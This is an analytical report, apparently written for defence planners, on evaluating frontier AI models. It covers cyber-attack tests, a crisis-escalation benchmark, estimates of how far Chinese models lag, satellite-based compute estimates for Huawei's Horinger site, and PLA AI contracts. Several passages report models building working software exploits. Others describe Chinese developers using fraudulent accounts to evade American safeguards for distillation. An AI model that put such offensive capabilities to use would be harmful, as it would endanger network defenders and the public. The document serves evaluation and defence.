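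GPT-6 Astra solved nothing in the most difficult category of Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, which supports this caution. One likely reason for the contrast with Zero Energy is that a network offers an attacker many possible routes, only one of which has to work, while a single well-built product offers fewer. Below the most difficult category, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy problems, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, so planners shouldn't assume that a model that fails at one level will fail at every harder one.

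Reported attacks have been less novel than those in the tests. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency can report only attacks that someone noticed, so better ones may have gone undetected. Still, the reports suggest that routine measures such as installing updates and controlling who can log in would stop much of what attackers currently do. Those measures are cheap enough to justify on the existing evidence. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that progress in frontier models has changed the risks for every organisation.

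The obvious next step is to test models on a range that people are defending. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, calls for such tests but warns that they are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. This makes models harder to compare, but it could be useful to a defence ministry. A test on a copy of one of the ministry's own networks, defended by its own staff, would show whether those staff could catch the model in time.

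Ministries can also test models on real code. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which government staff used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code, because simulated tests had given them only a limited understanding of real-world use. Such sessions can show whether a model helps defenders, which a successful attack on a simulated network does not show.

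### Measuring advice in a crisis

Planners have much less evidence outside cyber. One of the few public tests of military and diplomatic judgement is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI. It uses 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with different countries swapped in to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. A question might ask whether one country should respond to another's blockade with an attack, a show of force or neither.

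In one study, Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary published before the two presidents' May 2026 summit. In a follow-up study on nuclear decisions, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. The commentary presents escalation as a particular problem with Chinese models, but the first study supports this only weakly. Two American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller version of Llama 3.1, were about as escalatory as Qwen2. The larger Llama model leaned towards reducing conflict, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. Since two models from the same developer gave such different advice, a model's nationality is a poor guide to how escalatory its advice will be.

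Jensen and colleagues state that the questions have no objectively correct answers, so these percentages measure a model's preferences, not its error rate or skill. A model that always advised restraint would get the lowest escalation score, but it would be a poor adviser to a country under attack.

Swapping the countries is more useful, because testers can check for consistency without knowing the right answer. The models tended to recommend more escalation when advising the United States and Britain than when advising Russia or China. Some of this difference might be defensible, since countries differ in their power and alliances, but a ministry would want to know about it before letting a model draft options for ministers. Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which prompts with similar meanings but slightly different wording produced inconsistent recommendations in wargames.

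The benchmark is much further from military use than Zero Energy is. The models choose from a short list of options, no opponent reacts to their choice, and no staff officer questions the advice. The models are also old. A 2026 conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, added DeepSeek V3 but otherwise covered the same models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced with stronger ones. The results are a reason to test any model before using it for crisis advice, but little help in choosing a current one.

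According to the CSIS commentary, benchmarking for defence "remains thin". Most existing benchmarks were designed for commercial or academic purposes, though the commentary mentions one attempt to fill the gap, the Defense Benchmarking Suite. Logistics and targeting should be easier to test than diplomacy because they more often have outcomes that testers can score. For logistics, testers could simulate the loss of a bridge in a supply network and count how many units run out of fuel under the model's plan. For targeting, they could give the model old surveillance images whose contents analysts have since confirmed, and count the civilian vehicles it labels as military. Both tests would need realistic data that armed forces have and most AI developers don't, so defence ministries would probably have to build the tests themselves.

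## Measuring how far Chinese models lag

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a Chinese model if the developer publishes the weights. It can download them and run the model on servers it controls, where the developer can't see the questions. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers, have all published weights, so American and British testers have often measured their models within weeks of release.

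Testers usually report a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of another developer's model of equal measured ability. If a Chinese model released in June scores the same as an American one released the previous December, the lag is six months. Planners like this number because it helps them estimate how soon an adversary could have an ability that appears in an American model. But estimates published in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to a year, mostly because people were measuring different things.

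### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended, including the maximum amount of thinking. This was harder than using DeepSeek's online service, where the developer could add filters, change the model or keep a copy of the questions.

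A badly configured model can score below its true ability. To check for this, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and matched the score DeepSeek had published. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence that CAISI got the model's best performance on long tasks, where the choice of tools and supporting software also matters.

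CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It reported nine, covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, which their makers keep private. One was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers call "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen it.

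CAISI also made the comparison fair by giving every model the same token budget on each long task. It counted output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, at another 2%. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million new input tokens, but takes in 20 million altogether because it rereads its earlier work at every step. It has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under PortBench's limit of 1 million.

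### From test scores to a lag in months

CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method uses a table of which models solved which tasks to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. This accounts for differences in test difficulty, whereas a plain average would penalise models given harder tests. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some older than the nine it reported for DeepSeek.

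In the version CAISI uses, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

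CAISI sets the scale so that every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time, so the two models look almost equal on easy tests.

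The last step is to find an American model with a similar score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The best American models had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by much more than two weeks.

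The method's main weakness is that it sums up each model in one number. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but DeepSeek scored 34 percentage points lower on PortBench, so the size of its lag varies by test. CAISI also gives the five subjects equal weight, so advanced high-school mathematics counts for as much as cyber. A military planner would probably weight them differently and get a different lag.

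### Why DeepSeek's tests gave two months and CAISI's gave eight

V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, but only level with the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's benchmarks. DeepSeek could have got the better result without falsifying anything, by choosing which true results to publish.

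The scores below show where the difference came from.

| Benchmark | Public or private | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Public | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | Public | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 78% | 41% | 44% |
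| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | None reported | 46% |

DeepSeek was close behind on the public software test and far behind on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped by almost the same amount between the two tests. A simple explanation for both drops is that the public test has become too easy to separate strong models from middling ones. Contamination, meaning that the public questions and answers were in the model's training data, may also have helped DeepSeek, but these scores don't show it.

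One objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, though it has promised more, so readers have to trust an agency whose parent department promotes American AI. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, did little to reassure sceptics. CAISI announced it under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks", with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates".

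The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the gap, because the largest difference in the table is on the hacking exercises, which are public. DeepSeek's 32% on those exercises is less certain than the other scores, since CAISI ran only some of them and estimated the rest statistically. CAISI has also published findings that favour China. In 2025 it faulted DeepSeek's models on cost, but it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The best check is for another government to run its own tests, which Britain has done.

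### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

On 8 July, a few weeks after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing, CAISI released an evaluation of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so it was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber. Planners who are given a single figure for the lag should ask which ability it refers to.

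The evaluation also shows how much small testing choices can affect scores. Z.ai recommends a particular instruction for mathematics problems, and without it the model's scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI used the instruction and turned off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models. Its results again differed from the developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

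Britain's results were close to the American ones. In July, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills and found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on UK AISI's simulated networks. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so their results aren't fully independent, but the agreement makes the American figure harder to dismiss as propaganda.

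The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is less complete. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model before Moonshot published the weights, and the way it was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. They based the model's overall cyber score on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests attack-building on 41 flaws, all from the software behind the Chrome browser. The score therefore has a wide margin of error.

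Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but these scores include credit for partial progress. The most damaging result an attacker can achieve is to run any code they like on the target machine. The best American models did this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did it for none. For a planner worried about completed attacks, this failure matters more than Kimi K3's overall score.

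### Leaderboards and other rival measures

Kimi K3 looked far stronger in other assessments. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that "China has caught up in frontier AI".

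These results are consistent with the cyber tests, because a model can design attractive web pages and still fail to break into a browser. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four months behind. He noted that its published scores came from runs at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than its American rivals did. He expected it to be less impressive in practice than on benchmarks.

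The smallest published gaps are expressed as percentages. Stanford HAI's 2026 index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, a figure that Rogelberg (2026) traces to Arena scores. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% and called it the lowest on record. Stanford had already published a lower figure, so the two presumably come from different measures.

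Percentages of this kind mean very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. DeepSeek's 800 on CAISI's scale is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every score, the models would be exactly as far apart as before, but the gap would shrink to 4%. Arena's scale is similar, and 400 points are again worth a factor of ten in the odds. If the leader has about 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, so voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That figure is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but it is almost no evidence of whether a model can plan a supply route or attack a network.

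Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index and reports the gap in months. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. That comparison covers models from any country, so it doesn't prove that China's lag fell from seven months to four.

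Epoch's data also show that the lag of a single model can be uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index, with a plausible range of about 141 to 147. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, which puts the lag at more than seven months. The lag would be about five months if the true score was at the top of the range, and ten months or more if it was at the bottom. A change of a month or two between one Chinese model and the next may therefore be noise.

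### Estimates from autumn 2026

The newest estimates concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Testers who rely on downloads also had to wait for the weights.

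Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. That would make it level with the best closed models of January or February. In an analysis by Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software without human help. The same ability had led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos Preview model in April, which implies a shorter lag of four months, from April to August.

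Two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, took up this comparison in November. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concludes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cyber security. The assumption still just about holds on Epoch's index. The most likely reason for the difference is that the index averages over many cyber skills, while Anthropic looked mainly at one, which is among the most dangerous. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has argued for restrictions that would hurt its rival, so it is worth looking for other evidence.

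Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own tests that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, the security laboratory that tested OpenAI's Astra, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

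There is less evidence outside cyber. A September report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The autumn evidence supports a lag of four to seven months for released Chinese models. The lag is probably close to four months for building attacks from known flaws, and it is close to seven for carrying out long attacks.

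Even a good estimate goes out of date quickly, because testers measure the lag when a Chinese model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest. The gap then widens with every new American release until another Chinese model appears. GLM-5.3's lag in August was a poor guide to the gap in December, by which time OpenAI's Astra models had broken into UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

### How distillation narrows the gap

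Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. A developer might ask the stronger model to fix bugs in thousands of programs, keep the fixes that work, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the developer skip part of the expensive work of figuring out how to make a model solve hard problems. The developer still needs a capable model of its own to train.

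American developers try to stop competitors from collecting outputs on this scale. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to get around these safeguards. The committees, which were arguing for penalties against such copying, attribute much of China's "apparent progress" to it. There is little public evidence about particular models. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

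Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much better at coding than at attacking software, as The Decoder suggested. A likely reason is that safeguards on American models block many requests for working attacks, leaving developers who distil those models with few examples to learn from. If so, planners shouldn't count on the weakness lasting. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on attack code in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

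Whether a developer copied an ability or invented it matters a great deal when forecasting, though not when assessing today's threat. A developer that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the models it copies, and better checks on customers' accounts could slow it down. Neither is true of a developer that can make the same advances itself. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from copying, so it would be unwise to plan on the lag either disappearing or growing.

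### Models that nobody has released

All these estimates compare release dates, but developers may finish models long before they release them. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in July and releases it immediately, the measured lag is one month, even though the American company finished six months earlier.

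Restricted models cause a similar problem. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. The American lead was 20 or 36 percentage points, depending on whether the comparison includes Mythos Preview. Keeping a model private also protects it from distillation, because competitors can't collect its outputs.

CAISI can download only the models that a Chinese developer chooses to publish, so its results are a minimum estimate of what that developer's best model can do. Planners can learn even less from them about a model that a Chinese military laboratory might have trained in secret. China's shortage of computing capacity makes a large hidden lead unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a specialised model that is excellent at one military task.

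### Using the lag in planning

The lag is most useful for deciding how quickly to repair defences. If an American model shows a dangerous new cyber ability, planners should assume that anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability in four to seven months, and schedule repairs to finish well before then. The lag is much less useful for judging what the Chinese armed forces can do. According to a CNAS report, Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely (published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守*, 2026).

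An older model can still do serious harm. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House committees, they used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Low cost also makes up for some lack of skill, because an attacker can afford to try again. A model that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in four attempts, about the same as GPT-5.5's 93% chance in one. This assumes that defenders don't notice the first three attempts and that the attempts are independent, but in practice a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason.

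The CNAS report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week and covered only cyber. Three days is probably enough to run a few automated benchmarks and warn the people who defend important networks, though the scores would only be minimum estimates of the model's capabilities.

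The approach depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the House committees. If it imposes such restrictions, CAISI will have to test those models through the developers' own services, if it can access them at all, and planners will have to rely more on indirect evidence.

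## Tracking Chinese computing sites and army suppliers from public records

Some indirect evidence is already public. A large data centre is hard to hide from commercial satellites, and an army that wants companies to compete for its contracts has to advertise them. Researchers have used satellite images and contract notices to study how much compute a Chinese company has and who is selling AI to the Chinese armed forces. Neither question can be answered by testing a model.

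Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world by that measure. They used satellite images and public sources, and did not see any of the chips.

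### From cooling towers to chips

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and equipment on the roof or beside the building has to get rid of it. Satellites can photograph that equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and measure their size. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then they calculate IT power, the power available to the computers:

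IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The Horinger campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space. That left four buildings with a combined IT power of 286 megawatts (MW).

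The cooling method has done well in checks. Epoch AI's analysts estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers at a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where they had another reference figure, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. These checks slightly overstate the method's accuracy because the analysts tuned the model using the reference data. They expect estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

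American permits help analysts catch such mistakes. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and the generators' air-quality permits often give their number and size. Epoch AI has six separate sources on the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It has less paperwork for Horinger. One of the few official documents it cites there is a local government announcement that one building had passed a completion step.

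Because cooling equipment shows only what a building could run, the analysts looked for signs that it was operating: water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear in satellite images when the fans are moving. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), one building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI expected the fourth to start in December.

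A working building may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplies each building's power by 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, which contains more than Huawei's campus. The three working buildings could supply about 224 MW to computers, so Epoch AI counts 170 MW.

The type of chip is harder to establish because nobody can see it from above. Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, based on Huawei's disclosures.

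### Working the formula

The whole calculation comes down to one line:

capacity = usable power ÷ power per chip × performance per chip

Power per chip has to include the chip's share of the processors, memory and networking around it. When Epoch AI has no better data for a server, it adds 74% to the chip's own power. An analyst who left this out would overestimate the number of chips by 74%.

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip and average performance per chip of 0.72 H100s. Multiplying out, 170,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW × 0.72 gives about 81,600 H100-equivalents, which matches the published 81,000 apart from rounding. This shows how the figures are related but doesn't verify the estimate, because the 1.5 kW comes from dividing Epoch AI's own power estimate by its chip count.

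For comparison, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the American site, which uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The table changes one assumption about Horinger at a time.

| Assumption about Horinger | Usable power | Power per chip | Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 170 MW | 1.5 kW | 0.72 | 81,000 | 7% |
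| Every rack is full | 224 MW | 1.5 kW | 0.72 | 107,000 | 10% |
| Half the racks are full | 112 MW | 1.5 kW | 0.72 | 53,000 | 5% |
| The chips are Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT | 170 MW | 1.8 kW | 0.49 | 46,000 | 4% |
| The chips are Nvidia B200s and B300s | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 2.5 | 200,000 | 18% |

Surprisingly, the newer Ascend 950DT lowers the total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to install this chip in its next building at Horinger, and the figures in the table are derived from Epoch AI's projections for that building. H100-equivalents count only the theoretical peak of 8-bit operations per second, so they don't reflect improvements in memory or networking.

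Huawei is very unlikely to fill its own campus with a competitor's chips, so the Nvidia row matters more for other Chinese sites, where an analyst may not know whose chips are inside. The row also shows how misleading it would be to compare sites by electricity alone. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, so comparing them in megawatts would overrate Horinger by a factor of about two and a half.

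Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, which is 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Their statement that Horinger has less than a tenth of the American site's capacity is therefore probably true but not certain, but Horinger is far smaller across the whole range.

They also checked whether their chip count was plausible, and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. This supports the count less than it seems to, because they had used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

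### What the size of a site reveals about training

Having more compute in one place makes it easier to train a more capable model, so the largest sites are a rough guide to who can attempt the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's records, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

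Yet released Chinese models trail American ones by only about four to seven months. Distillation and more efficient training may partly explain why the gap is so small. Another likely explanation is that Chinese developers use compute that would not appear in photographs of Inner Mongolia.

Much of that compute is abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese users' remote access to foreign cloud services amounts to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Government policy also favours computing abroad, since Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this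 year*.

Chinese developers also have technical reasons to go abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. Because of these software problems, 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips probably do less useful training than 81,000 H100s.

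Satellites can photograph data centres outside China as easily as those inside it, but the images can't identify the customers. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceX's AI division owns the chips, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless it adopts something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Planners who want to estimate a Chinese developer's total compute would probably learn more from cloud companies' customer records than from more satellite images.

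Large sites may also not be used for training, and sites that train models would probably look much the same from above as sites that only run them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. At the performance listed in the table, that is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much computing power as Horinger. But DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and currently has no plans to train on them.

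Epoch AI warns that its database may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. It estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Its figures for a single campus are therefore much more reliable than a national total calculated by adding up the listed sites.

Construction gives planners a long warning. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. Only one new building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028, bringing the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 should have 1,824,000 H100-equivalents a year before that. One report suggests Horinger could eventually grow to 50 buildings, but planners needn't act on that until workers start clearing land for them.

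### Who sells AI to the Chinese army

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish notices when they award contracts. These notices provide evidence of military buying, whereas even a perfect count of Huawei's chips wouldn't show whether the PLA uses any of them. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's CSET collected 2,857 AI-related notices published between January 2023 and December 2024.

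The researchers found the 2,857 AI-related notices with keyword searches and language models. They also used language models to extract the winner, price and competing bidders from each notice, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as drones and translation systems, so 2,857 is not a count of AI weapons.

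In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to any parent organisations the subsidiaries named. Using the organisations' own disclosures, they classed companies that reported state ownership as state-owned enterprises, universities and institutes as research institutions, and companies that reported no state ownership as "nontraditional vendors". By this definition, 243 of the 338, or 72%, were nontraditional vendors.

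The money went mostly to the older suppliers, as the contracts with published values show.

| Type of supplier | Total value | Share of the three totals | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

The 72% is the better guide to how widely the PLA looks for suppliers, and the 26% to who builds its larger AI systems. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise, and 11 of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

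The label "nontraditional" is based on what a company reports about its ownership, not on its experience or connections, so it does not establish that a company is private and new to defence, even though two-thirds of these companies started after 2010. The leading nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when ownership reportedly passed to a group of iFlytek executives. iFlytek had already helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, and the United States had put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

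The study's evidence that newcomers compete on equal terms is weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61%) and state-owned enterprises (63%). But each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The researchers also calculated these rates only for organisations that had won at least twice, which excludes every company that bid repeatedly and never won.

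The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study gives 16%. The increase could mean that the PLA bought more AI, or that it published notices for a larger share of its purchases.

### What contract notices leave out

The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The notices exclude classified contracts and contracts that the PLA offers by invitation or gives to a single supplier without competition. McFaul and colleagues point out that success in a public contract can lead to such private work. A company may therefore disappear from the notices because the PLA liked its product and ordered more in private, which an outsider could easily mistake for failure.

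Free software leaves no contract either, whether it is an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba or a program written by volunteers. A contractor might also build a product around a free model without the notice mentioning it. If this is common, the notices could miss much of the PLA's everyday use of language models while still recording its purchases of drones and sensors fairly well.

The most important gap for defence planners is that a notice records an award made before the supplier has delivered anything. In January 2024, Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". The price is more typical of a small research project than of a machine that helps to command a battle, as the name suggests. An award notice would not show whether the university finished the system or whether any officer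 has used it.

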